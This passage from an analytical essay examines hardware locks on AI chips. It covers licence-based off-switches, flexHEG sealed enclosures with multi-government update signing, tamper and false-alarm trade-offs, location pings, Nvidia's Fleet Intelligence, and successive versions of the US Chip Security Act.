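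Physical delivery is practical because each chip's challenges take up only about 10 kilobytes. Those from 100,000 chips would fit on a one-gigabyte memory stick. Someone would take the stick to the authoriser and bring back the licences. The chips would have to stay powered throughout, since another restart would presumably produce new challenges and make the licences useless. A thief who stole the licences on the way could not use them in other chips, because those chips would have different challenges.

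The greater danger is that the challenges came from the wrong chips. A challenge is a random number that doesn't show which chip produced it, and Petrie's main type of block has no secret key that could identify it. An approved owner could falsely report a power cut, request a second set of licences and use them to run smuggled chips. To prevent this, another part of the chip could sign the request with its own key, although an owner might extract that key. Alternatively, an inspector could visit the data centre, which would delay recovery but provide better evidence than the request alone.

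Licences could also limit a chip's speed instead of stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues include reduced capacity among the possible penalties for an expired licence, and a baseline ruleset could also preserve certain uses. An honest owner could keep essential services running during an outage. But 10,000 smuggled chips at a tenth of their normal speed would still provide roughly the computing power of 1,000 unrestricted ones.

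### When a lock breaks by itself

Using thousands of blocks also gives the chip more parts that can fail. Suppose that each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and that any failure stops the chip. About 0.1% of chips with 1,000 blocks would fail this way, and about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects the methods that chip designers use for other components to reduce the risk.

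Designers often include spare circuits so that a chip can work around a broken part, but this may not suit a security block, because an attacker could use the same workaround to bypass it. Turning off the faulty block together with the circuits it controls would be safer. The owner would lose a little capacity, and an attacker would gain nothing by breaking blocks on purpose. This would work if the block controls one of many identical calculating units, but probably not if it controls a switch that all the data has to pass through.

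Petrie suggests sensors that reset a block's allowance if they detect an attempt to disrupt it with a sudden change in voltage. A disturbance in the power supply of an honest owner's data centre might also trigger them, but a new licence would get the block working again. As long as the authoriser is reachable, this makes a false alarm much easier to fix than it would be with a fuse or an erased key.

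A design error would be much worse, because every chip of that model would have it and no firmware update could change the circuits. Petrie would therefore use several different block designs, so that an attacker who found a flaw in one would still have to defeat the others. But the chip runs only if every type of block works, so each additional design is another possible cause of a lockout for honest owners.

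### When the cryptography itself is weak

Petrie's main block checks licences with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which algorithms were affected. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

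It is unclear whether ECDSA is affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." That would include ECDSA, but Prince gave no details, and a weakness that exposes encrypted messages does not necessarily let anyone forge signatures.

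If someone could calculate the authoriser's private key from the public one, safes and multiple signers would offer no protection. Separate keys for each batch would only make the forger repeat the calculation. Honest owners would not lose access, since their chips would still accept genuine licences. If the authoriser stopped licensing the affected model, this would shut down only honest owners' chips, because forgers could make their own licences.

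Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. They can do this largely in software, but the owner of a chip with ECDSA built into its circuits would have to replace the chip. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the best measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms rather than faith in any one of them. By that measure, a lock with a fixed algorithm is a poor choice for hardware that people expect to use for years.

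Petrie's firmware design could switch to a new algorithm through an update, but this would protect the lock only if the chip's start-up check was also secure. If that check was fixed in the chip and used a broken algorithm, an attacker could sign firmware that removed the lock, even after the owner had installed the manufacturer's update.

Petrie anticipated that an algorithm might be broken, and recommends that some blocks use post-quantum signatures and others avoid public-key cryptography. Someone who could forge ECDSA licences would still have to defeat these other blocks. The December announcement strengthens the case for this mixture, although the mixture makes recovery harder. In one variant, each block shares a secret key with the authoriser, which must keep a copy. The keys for a billion blocks would take up only 32 gigabytes, so a thief could carry them off on a memory stick. If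 the authoriser lost its copy, the chips would stop.

Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most half the secret. Guessing a licence would then take about a year at one attempt per second. But every restart requires another licence, so a chip that restarted weekly would use about 260 in five years and reveal roughly 73% of its secret. Guessing a licence would then take only a few hours. The authoriser could protect the secret by limiting the number of licences, but an honest owner whose machines restarted often would eventually run out of them.

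## Sealed enclosures and shared control of updates: the flexHEG proposal

Petrie's off-switches fix the lock's keys and algorithms in the silicon, so a mistake in either lasts as long as the chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would let people change a lock's rules after the chip is in use. A second processor would check what the AI chip is doing, a sealed enclosure would protect both from tampering by the owner, and several governments might have to agree on any change to the rules. Three reports from April 2025, commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, describe the proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the overview.

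### A second processor in a sealed box

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read all the data and instructions that pass between them. An owner might use it only for reporting, in which case it would sign statements such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", which the owner could show to a regulator without revealing the model. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules by blocking any work that breaks them. For example, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed a safety check. Because rival states would have to trust the same processor, the proposal calls for a design that anyone can inspect.

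David Dalrymple, one of the authors, came up with the idea, and his original vision was stricter. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* required that nobody be able to bypass the checks, even with highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The chip would enforce its rules on its own, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

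The 2025 reports dropped part of this proposal. A chip cannot detect whether its owner has malicious intentions, and nobody could justify complete trust in an enclosure that had never been widely used. Inspectors would therefore have to visit, which would require a register of chip owners and locations.

### When the enclosure detects tampering

A flexHEG enclosure could respond to tampering in several ways, and the choice determines what an honest owner loses in a false alarm.

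| Response | What an honest owner loses | Possible way back |
|---|---|---|
| Show that someone opened it | Nothing until an inspector asks | Inspection and a new seal |
| Erase the chip's keys | Any data that needs those keys, and the ability to prove what the chip is doing | Inspection and new keys |
| Erase the start-up code | Use of the chip | The manufacturer reloads the code |
| Destroy part of the chip | The chip | None |

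In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) match the response to tampering to the purpose of the lock. If the purpose is to keep secrets safe, the enclosure should erase the data and keys, and someone should find out that it has done so. Each chip could regularly send an "all OK" signal, and inspectors would investigate any chip that stopped sending it.

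A lock that has to enforce future rules needs a stronger response to tampering. An attacker who doesn't care about the data could open the enclosure, disconnect the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before the attacker can disconnect the processor. They say it could do this with a surge of voltage, one-time switches spread through the chip, or a reactive material that burns the chip's components.

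A milder option would derive a key from the physical properties of the enclosure and use it to encrypt firmware that the chip needs to run. Opening the enclosure would change those properties, destroying the key. After a false alarm, the manufacturer could presumably restore the chip by supplying the firmware again. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee could leak the firmware, and an attacker could then use one copy to restart every chip they had opened.

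Petrie and colleagues propose separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor has to accept messages and updates from outside. If it could also destroy the chip, anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw in its software might destroy every flexHEG chip they could reach, and no recovery path could restore them. Separation means an attacker would have to disturb each enclosure in person. An authority could still stop chips remotely by withholding an update, but it could start them again once it had settled the dispute.

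This separation also has a drawback for honest owners. If a batch of enclosures had an oversensitive sensor, the manufacturer could not correct it remotely, because any channel that could reduce the sensor's sensitivity would also be useful to an attacker.

The sensors must keep working when the chip is unplugged, or an attacker could cut the power before tampering with it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggested batteries, a power supply during shipping, and a fail-safe that would destroy the chip if the power ran out. This is an extreme way of failing closed, because a chip that spent too long in a warehouse or at customs would destroy itself even if nobody had touched it.

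### How rare false alarms would have to be

Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives among their design goals but set no figure. At one false alarm per million chips per day, a cluster of 100,000 separately enclosed chips would lose about 37 a year if the tamper response destroyed the chip. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using many sensors, each able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the enclosure by disabling one. If each enclosure had ten sensors, each with that false-alarm rate, the cluster would lose about 365 chips a year. Requiring two sensors to detect tampering before triggering the response would make false alarms much rarer, but an attack that only one sensor detected would succeed.

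Measuring such a low rate would take a long time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, to check among other things that tampering sets off the disabling mechanism. Those tests wouldn't show how often the mechanism goes off without tampering. At the one-in-a-million rate, testers would have to run 1,000 devices for almost three years to expect a single false alarm.

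The guarantee processor can also mistake permitted work for forbidden work, and the developer may not want to reveal a secret project to get it unblocked. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer instead demonstrate the same error on a different, permitted workload. This is a promising form of appeal because it reveals the fault while keeping the project secret. The demonstration doesn't prove that the original work was permitted, but the authoriser could correct the check and run it again.

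### Repairing a chip that nobody may open

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody reopen a sealed enclosure, since an owner could use a repair as cover for tampering. But AI chips fail too often for this to be easy. They cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 Nvidia chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems, which makes at most about 360. If a third of those had required opening an enclosure, the yearly repair rate would be about 5% of the chips.

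The more chips an enclosure holds, the sooner one of them will fail. Larger enclosures are nevertheless attractive because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, so engineers could probably design them faster. One obvious size is Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. If each chip has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, and faults are independent, the chance that none of the 72 will need one is:

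0.95^72 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

In other words, 39 out of 40 racks would develop a fault within a year that someone would normally open the rack to fix.

An owner could plan for this by buying more chips than they need. If the work requires only 64 of the 72, the rack would have about a 99% chance of still having enough working chips after one year. After four years, an average of 13 chips would have failed, which is more than the eight spares. The NVL72's chips connect through central switches, so the rest can keep working when one fails. Spare chips are harder to use in the grid layout that Google uses, because a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. Spare chips also don't help if a cooling pipe leaks inside the enclosure.

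A tamper-evident enclosure makes repair much simpler. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and a technician could open and reseal it while an inspector watched. A false alarm would lead to an inspection rather than disable the rack. Petrie and Aarne put this kind of enclosure first in their development plan and estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take two to ten person-years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI hardware generally, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites.

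Tamper evidence works only where inspectors can go. In a country that doesn't admit inspectors, a smuggler can break the seal and the chip will keep running. But for chips that stay in known data centres, tamper evidence seems much better than self-destruction, because the owner can resolve a mistake with some time and paperwork.

Another approach puts the controls in the building more than in the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility, with inspectors, cameras and, as a last resort, a way to cut the power to the whole site. The paper compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches. Cutting the power stops every customer in the building, but it requires no special chip, and whoever cut the power can restore it.

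### How many signatures an update should need

Changing the rules on a flexHEG chip would require new firmware, which the guarantee processor would accept only with enough signatures. Petrie and Aarne describe a k-of-n scheme, in which signatures from any k of the n key holders are enough. No government or company could then impose a rule alone.

A higher k reduces the risk from theft but increases the risk from loss, because a thief needs k keys to approve an update, and nobody can approve one if fewer than k keys survive. Suppose there are five key holders, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 2% chance of being lost in a year, all independent.

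| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that too few keys survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.0000003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.00008% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 9.6% |

There are ten ways to choose three keys out of five, so the chance of theft under a 3-of-5 scheme is roughly 10 × 0.01^3, or 1 in 100,000. The chance of a lockout is about 1 in 13,000. Both are far smaller than the risk with a single key.

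In practice, the risks to the keys would not be independent. If all five holders bought the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key, as could a weakness in the signature algorithm. A war could destroy several keys at once. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that exposes all five keys would make the risk of theft under 3 of 5 about 100 times the figure in the table. Key holders could reduce this risk by using different equipment and staff in different countries.

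The table also leaves out the case where a government still has its key but refuses to sign, which has the same effect on a chip's owner as if the government had lost it.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto anyway. Without one, a state could not stop the others from passing a rule that slowed down chips or models used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie's basic design therefore requires every approver to sign each new rule, as shown in the bottom row of the table. Whether a 9.6% yearly chance of losing a necessary key is tolerable depends on what the chips do when no update arrives.

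### Updates that expire

Owners would have little reason to install an update that added restrictions, so Petrie and colleagues would give each update an expiry date, for example three months away. If the owner had not installed a newer one by then, the chip would stop working. The owner could bring in updates through any channel, including a link that lets data in but not out, so the chips would not need an internet connection.

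If updates expire, a disagreement among the approvers could stop every flexHEG chip in the world. Aarne and Petrie also consider an approver causing this deliberately, by secretly finding a way round the lock on its own chips and then refusing to sign updates for everyone else's. To prevent this, they would let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current update. With five approvers, a new rule would need all five signatures, but an extension would need only three. If one approver lost its key, no one could change the rules, but the chips would keep running.

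The freeze could be permanent. An update can change the list of approvers, but that update would also need the missing signature, and so would any security fix. The designers could let the remaining approvers replace a lost key, but then four governments could remove the fifth by claiming it had lost its key.

Extensions also let approvers cheat. A few of them could publicly agree to a stricter update while secretly extending the old one for their own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but also makes it easier for a small group to demand concessions from everyone else by refusing to sign.

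As another remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and so cannot approve two conflicting updates. They propose using a flexHEG guarantee processor for this. A false tamper alarm could then erase an approver's key, so the approvers would have to allow for losing keys this way.

Designers could also let owners decide whether to update. Owners would then accept only changes that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. This would protect owners from abusive new rules, but nobody could make them fix a flaw in the original firmware.

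### A minimum that nobody can take away

If an update expired, a baseline ruleset would let the chip fall back on a minimum set of permitted uses instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues compare the ruleset to a bill of rights and suggest two kinds of use that it might protect. One is any computation on a cluster that is too small to be dangerous and has only a slow connection to the outside. The other is specific work that authorities have approved irrevocably, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. A hospital that relied on an approved model could keep using it while governments argued over the next update.

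A baseline would also limit what the authorities could do with the lock. Aarne and Petrie think states might be more willing to give up a veto if they could always fall back on the baseline, though major powers would probably still refuse to go without advanced AI research indefinitely.

The authors also raise the main objection, which is that a baseline protects owners only if nobody can withdraw it, so its flaws are just as hard to remove. If someone discovered how to combine several small, permitted clusters into a large one, the approvers could publish a fix, but they would need users' cooperation to install it. Users who wanted to exploit the flaw would be the most likely to refuse, and they could reach the baseline at any time by letting their updates expire. Irrevocable approvals carry a similar risk, because people may discover a dangerous use for a model long after its release.

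It is also hard to set a baseline that allows enough use to protect owners without weakening the rules. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its performance. That would be of little use to a smuggler, but also to most honest owners. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing chips by degrees and according to the type of work. That would allow a more finely adjusted baseline, although someone would still have to choose the settings.

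Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very challenging to build into early versions and suggest that designers could perhaps add it later. The first owners would then have the least protection when mistakes are most likely.

### Chips that stop in the wrong place

A flexHEG chip could also shut down or restrict itself if a timed location check failed to place it near a trusted server, called a landmark. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Because the design would be public, buyers would at least know that a location rule existed, unlike the Polish railways whose trains stopped in rival workshops.

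The rule could give whoever runs the landmarks power over individual owners. If each chip identifies itself, the operator can shut one down by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest anonymous messages, or pings, which would let a chip measure the delay without identifying itself. The operator would then not know which pings to ignore. They acknowledge that an operator could get round this by refusing to answer anonymous pings. Anonymity would also help some thieves, because the operator could not identify and ignore a stolen chip that was still in a permitted region.

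Their other safeguard is for chips to trust landmarks run by several states, so that an honest owner could keep using the chips if one state's servers failed or its government tried to shut the owner out. But if approval from any one landmark is enough, this is a 1-of-n rule and has the weakness shown in the top row of the table. A single uncooperative state, or a thief with one landmark's key, could approve chips in places that the other states had forbidden. Requiring approval from two states' landmarks would reduce that risk but make lockouts more likely.

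All of this assumes that the responses come from the right chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's identity key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Anyone using this method in a lock would first need to know whether a chip's fingerprint changes with age or after a repair, because a change could shut out the chip's honest owner.

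### Prototypes and critics

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements can help identify the type of work the chip is doing, but the prototype is far from a sealed device that can block forbidden work and survive an attack.

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated flexHEG as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gave the lowest rating, "speculative", to requiring several parties to approve a training run. Nobody had built a prototype, and it was unclear how to manage the keys or what should happen if a signatory did not respond. Aarne and Petrie's extension rule partly answers the last question for updates, but nobody has implemented it yet. Ansari also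 expects many states to reject any system that lets others disable their chips remotely. Sharing that power among several countries might help, but nobody has designed this in detail.

Ansari also objects that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure. If it breaks, a working AI chip becomes useless. Petrie and Aarne had suggested using three processors from different manufacturers and settling disagreements by vote, so the chip could survive one failing. This is better for owners than a two-processor design that Aarne and Petrie consider for rival blocs, which would lock the device whenever the two outputs differed. But extra processors add cost, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how passing all of a chip's data through even one affects performance.

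Petrie and Aarne estimated that built-in versions would also take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work to replace other chips in frontier AI development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that full governance built into chips is not yet available for most hardware. Operators could add seals, cameras and some kinds of guarantee processor to existing machines sooner.

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original vision is probably to use flexHEG for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and without forced updates. An authority then could not shut out an honest owner by withholding a signature, but it also could not stop a smuggler that way.

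## The dispute over kill switches in American and Chinese policy

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator told the company to explain the risk and submit supporting documents. Its statement gave no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and unnamed American experts who, the regulator said, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

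Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. This denial is weak evidence, since a company with a hidden lock would presumably deny it too. Researchers exposed the locks in the Polish trains by reading the trains' software. Finding a hidden function in a chip's circuits is much harder, and a failed search doesn't prove that there isn't one.

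China was also encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the summons may have served industrial policy as well as security. But the suspicion had some basis in American proposals. The *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would have required the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illegally. The proposal did not target Chinese companies that had bought H20s legally, but they had no way to be sure that Washington would never use such a feature against them.

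### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in a blog post on 5 August 2025, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He was responding both to Beijing and to Americans who wanted their government to be able to disable exported chips.

Reber argued that a hidden way to control a chip would help hackers and hostile governments, because nobody can ensure that only the intended people will use it. A company can patch faulty software, he argued, but a switch built into hardware would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected the comparison with phones, because finding or wiping a lost phone is an optional software feature that its owner controls.

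He is right about phones, because even California's compulsory activation locks let the owner opt out. An opt-out would defeat the purpose of a lock meant to restrain the owner. His point about permanence also applies to Petrie's off-switches.

The argument about hidden controls is weaker against the published designs, because chip owners would know about the lock and outsiders could look for flaws in it. But publishing a design doesn't limit the power of whoever holds the signing key.

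Nvidia's denial also doesn't address the control it already has through software updates. Its chips run firmware that it signs, and in 2021 it used a driver and firmware to slow its own graphics cards during cryptocurrency mining. It could presumably restrict an AI chip in the same way, although the customer would have to install the update and this wouldn't be a kill switch in Reber's sense. A foreign buyer therefore has to trust what Nvidia will sign in future as well as what the chip contains today.

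### What a location ping can prove

Reber's objections mostly concern control, and a location check that only reports leaves control with the owner. Such a check still raises concerns about privacy and new flaws in the software that answers it. However, someone who steals a location server's key can corrupt the reports but cannot shut down a data centre.

A location check can catch smuggling just by ruling out certain countries, without finding a chip's exact position. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be on the Chinese mainland or Hainan, which are almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

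The check is much harder to pass near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out that the chip was in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and network equipment adds more delay, so a compliant data centre in northern Vietnam might fail the check every day unless it had a server very close by.

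Delay can only make a chip look further away than it is, so a slow reply is poor evidence that the chip has been smuggled. A fast reply is good evidence that it hasn't been, as long as its secret key is safe, because a smuggler can't make a distant chip look near without that key or some way to use it from a permitted place.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia made the same distinction between reporting and control when it introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. "There is no kill switch", the company told CNBC in a statement that Vietnam Star republished. It described the data as "read-only telemetry", meaning that machines send measurements to Nvidia but Nvidia cannot control the machines.

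Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a small program that customers install on their servers. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the program shows operators all their chips around the world, monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from server data and communication delays. The program is open source, so a suspicious customer can read the code that runs on its servers, whereas the regulator in Beijing could not inspect the H20's circuits in this way.

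Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in May 2026, free, for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip generations. Joining was voluntary, and smugglers would not choose to enrol their chips. Tom's Hardware had noted that voluntary enrolment might limit the service's value against them.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said the system covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company sells millions a year, so most were not covered. The requirement it announced that day applies only to foreign "neoclouds", younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. A neocloud that stops reporting would at least give inspectors a reason to visit, and Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites in person.

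Nvidia did not explain in its announcement what would happen to a customer whose chips failed a location check, or how long the customer would have to fix the problem. The software can't disable the chips, but Nvidia could refuse to sell the customer more of them. If a network fault caused the failed check, that could be a serious penalty for a growing cloud company.

### Whether tracking is feasible

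This software makes the industry's public objection harder to accept in full. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

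Foster wants the bill to pass and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. But Fleet Intelligence already does much of what he described, so he is probably right about the basic capability. The association may also have had a point, since it was speaking for companies with less experience of such software than Nvidia, and about a legal duty that would apply to every covered export. A tool that works for willing customers is still untested against people trying to deceive it. Foster's account was about tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could build a secure kill switch or would agree to do so.

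### Three versions of the Chip Security Act

The act has moved away from disabling chips as it has gone through Congress. Its main requirement has also loosened, as a comparison of Cotton's bill with two House texts shows. The first, which Rehman quotes, is the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The second is the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan drafted to add the measure to the annual defence bill.

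| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that verifies its location | A mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it | The same as in March |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Limit on the requirement | Techniques that are feasible at enactment | Such techniques, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Such techniques, as far as they fit Commerce's own recommendations |

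Under the June text, Commerce would send Congress its recommendations within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. The recommended mechanisms would have to be effective, feasible and affordable, and preserve American leadership in technology. Commerce could weaken the requirement by recommending little. Rehman thinks the deadlines are far too long and assumes industry pressure extended them. The extra time is useful for honest owners, because a rushed location check is more likely to report them wrongly.

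The later stages changed more in the June amendment. Cotton's bill would have had Commerce study ways to verify what chips were computing and ways to modify illegally acquired chips. Commerce would have had to require any further mechanism it judged appropriate. The amendment omits both subjects from its list of studies. It would have Commerce assess possible improvements within two years and then annually for three years, and Commerce could require those improvements but would not have to.

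### Audits, company statements and pings

The June amendment lists several kinds of mechanism that Commerce could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips
- periodic statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for every chip
- location pings from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
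- other mechanisms, or combinations, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination

The requirements could vary by region and company. A large American cloud company might only have to account for its chips, while a little-known operator in a smuggling hub might have to answer pings.

Audits require no change to the chip, and an inspector can account for unusual circumstances by, for example, looking at a repair ticket. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that an operator with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. In Malaysia, a smuggler set up a display for inspectors, which shows that a single expected visit may prove little. Unannounced visits would provide better evidence, and although they would inconvenience honest operators, they wouldn't stop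 anyone's machines.

The "attestations" in the draft are statements made by people at the company and do not require a chip to sign anything. The company must certify that it keeps secure control of the chips from operation to disposal. The certification covers repairs only if the company does or directly supervises them. This leaves a gap when a faulty chip goes to its manufacturer or an independent workshop, and Commerce's rules would need to establish who accounts for the chip while it is away.

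Pings are the strictest of the three named methods and the easiest to automate. They also cause the most false alarms, because a server failure or a rerouted cable can trigger alarms for thousands of chips that haven't moved.

### Time to verify or repair

The June amendment provides for such faults. Commerce's final rule may require someone to tell its export control bureau whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden destination. If it does, the rule must take into account "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism.

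Allowing time for repairs matters more under the June version than it would have under Cotton's bill, which required a report only when a licence holder had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The June version can require a report merely because there is no confirmation, so without time for repairs, any network fault could put an honest owner on a list of suspected smugglers.

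Suppose 100,000 chips are checked once a day, and one in a thousand fails because of an ordinary fault. Commerce would receive 100 false reports a day. If owners could fix 95% of these faults within three days, a three-day grace period would reduce false reports to about five a day. Inspectors would then have time to examine the remaining cases, including any real smuggling.

A smuggler could use those three days to move a chip abroad while claiming to repair it. But the chip would keep running with or without the allowance, so the allowance would mainly delay the investigation. Adding three days to an expiring licence would be worse for the authoriser, because a suspect would gain three days of computing.

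The amendment leaves the length of the allowance to Commerce. It puts missed pings and evidence of tampering under the same reporting duty, but doesn't specify whether both should get the same allowance. A short deadline would make sense for a broken seal, since an inspector would want to see the seal before anyone replaced it.

It is also unclear who would have to report, and Commerce would ask the public for advice on that. If the duty fell on the original exporter, the current owner might know why a check had failed but have no direct way to tell the government.

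Owners would have few formal remedies if Commerce got the facts wrong. The amendment lets the department keep a record of each chip's location and user, but includes no procedure for correcting errors in it. It also applies part of the 2018 export control law that exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies in court. Even if a chip kept working, an error could damage its owner's reputation, which might make it harder for the owner to buy more chips.

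### What the kill-switch clause leaves open

The amendment's provision on kill switches is narrower than a ban. Under it, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing means restricting a chip according to where it is). The same applies to requiring a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

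Because the clause uses the word "direct", it prevents anyone from reading the act as an order to the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, but it doesn't expressly forbid the Secretary from choosing to require one. A company opposing such a requirement could argue that Congress plainly meant to keep disabling mechanisms out of the programme, and that the main requirement covers only verification. The government could point to the later "enhanced" mechanisms, for which the amendment requires Commerce to study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The company's reading seems better, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by writing that the Secretary may not require such a mechanism.

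The clause on hardware is narrower still. It covers only location checks, so it would not rule out a requirement for tamper-evident seals or other physical protection. Keeping location checks in software or firmware helps with recovery, since a manufacturer can correct a faulty check with an update. But the checks then depend on how well existing chips protect their keys, and that protection may be too weak against an owner with a laboratory.

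The amendment doesn't prevent manufacturers from installing locks voluntarily either. It would have Commerce develop incentives for adopting security mechanisms and recommend where export rules could be relaxed for chips that have them. A manufacturer might add a stronger lock than the law required to sell to more countries. Buyers could face similar pressure. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips. Buyers who couldn't manage without the chips would have to accept a lock offered on those terms.

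The amendment states that it does not limit the Commerce Department's authority under export control law, and Commerce can already refuse an export licence or attach conditions to one. A future administration might try to make a disabling mechanism a condition of a particular sale. The legality of that condition would depend on the law behind the licence, and the kill-switch clause would offer the buyer little protection because it applies only to the new section.

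If either route did lead to a lock, the amendment would not require a recovery path, whereas California's phone law requires that an authorised user be able to reverse the lock. The June text protects owners mainly by not ordering anyone to build a lock, so it has no rules on notice, appeals or replacement keys. Its waiver lets the Secretary suspend requirements that place an undue burden on American competitiveness, but only after further findings and 30 days' notice to Congress. The waiver is meant for industry-wide problems and would not help a single locked-out data centre.

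The section would apply only to chips abroad. An American owner would have no duties under it, while a lawful buyer in Malaysia would depend on a foreign government to recognise and correct its mistakes.

### The bill in early December 2026

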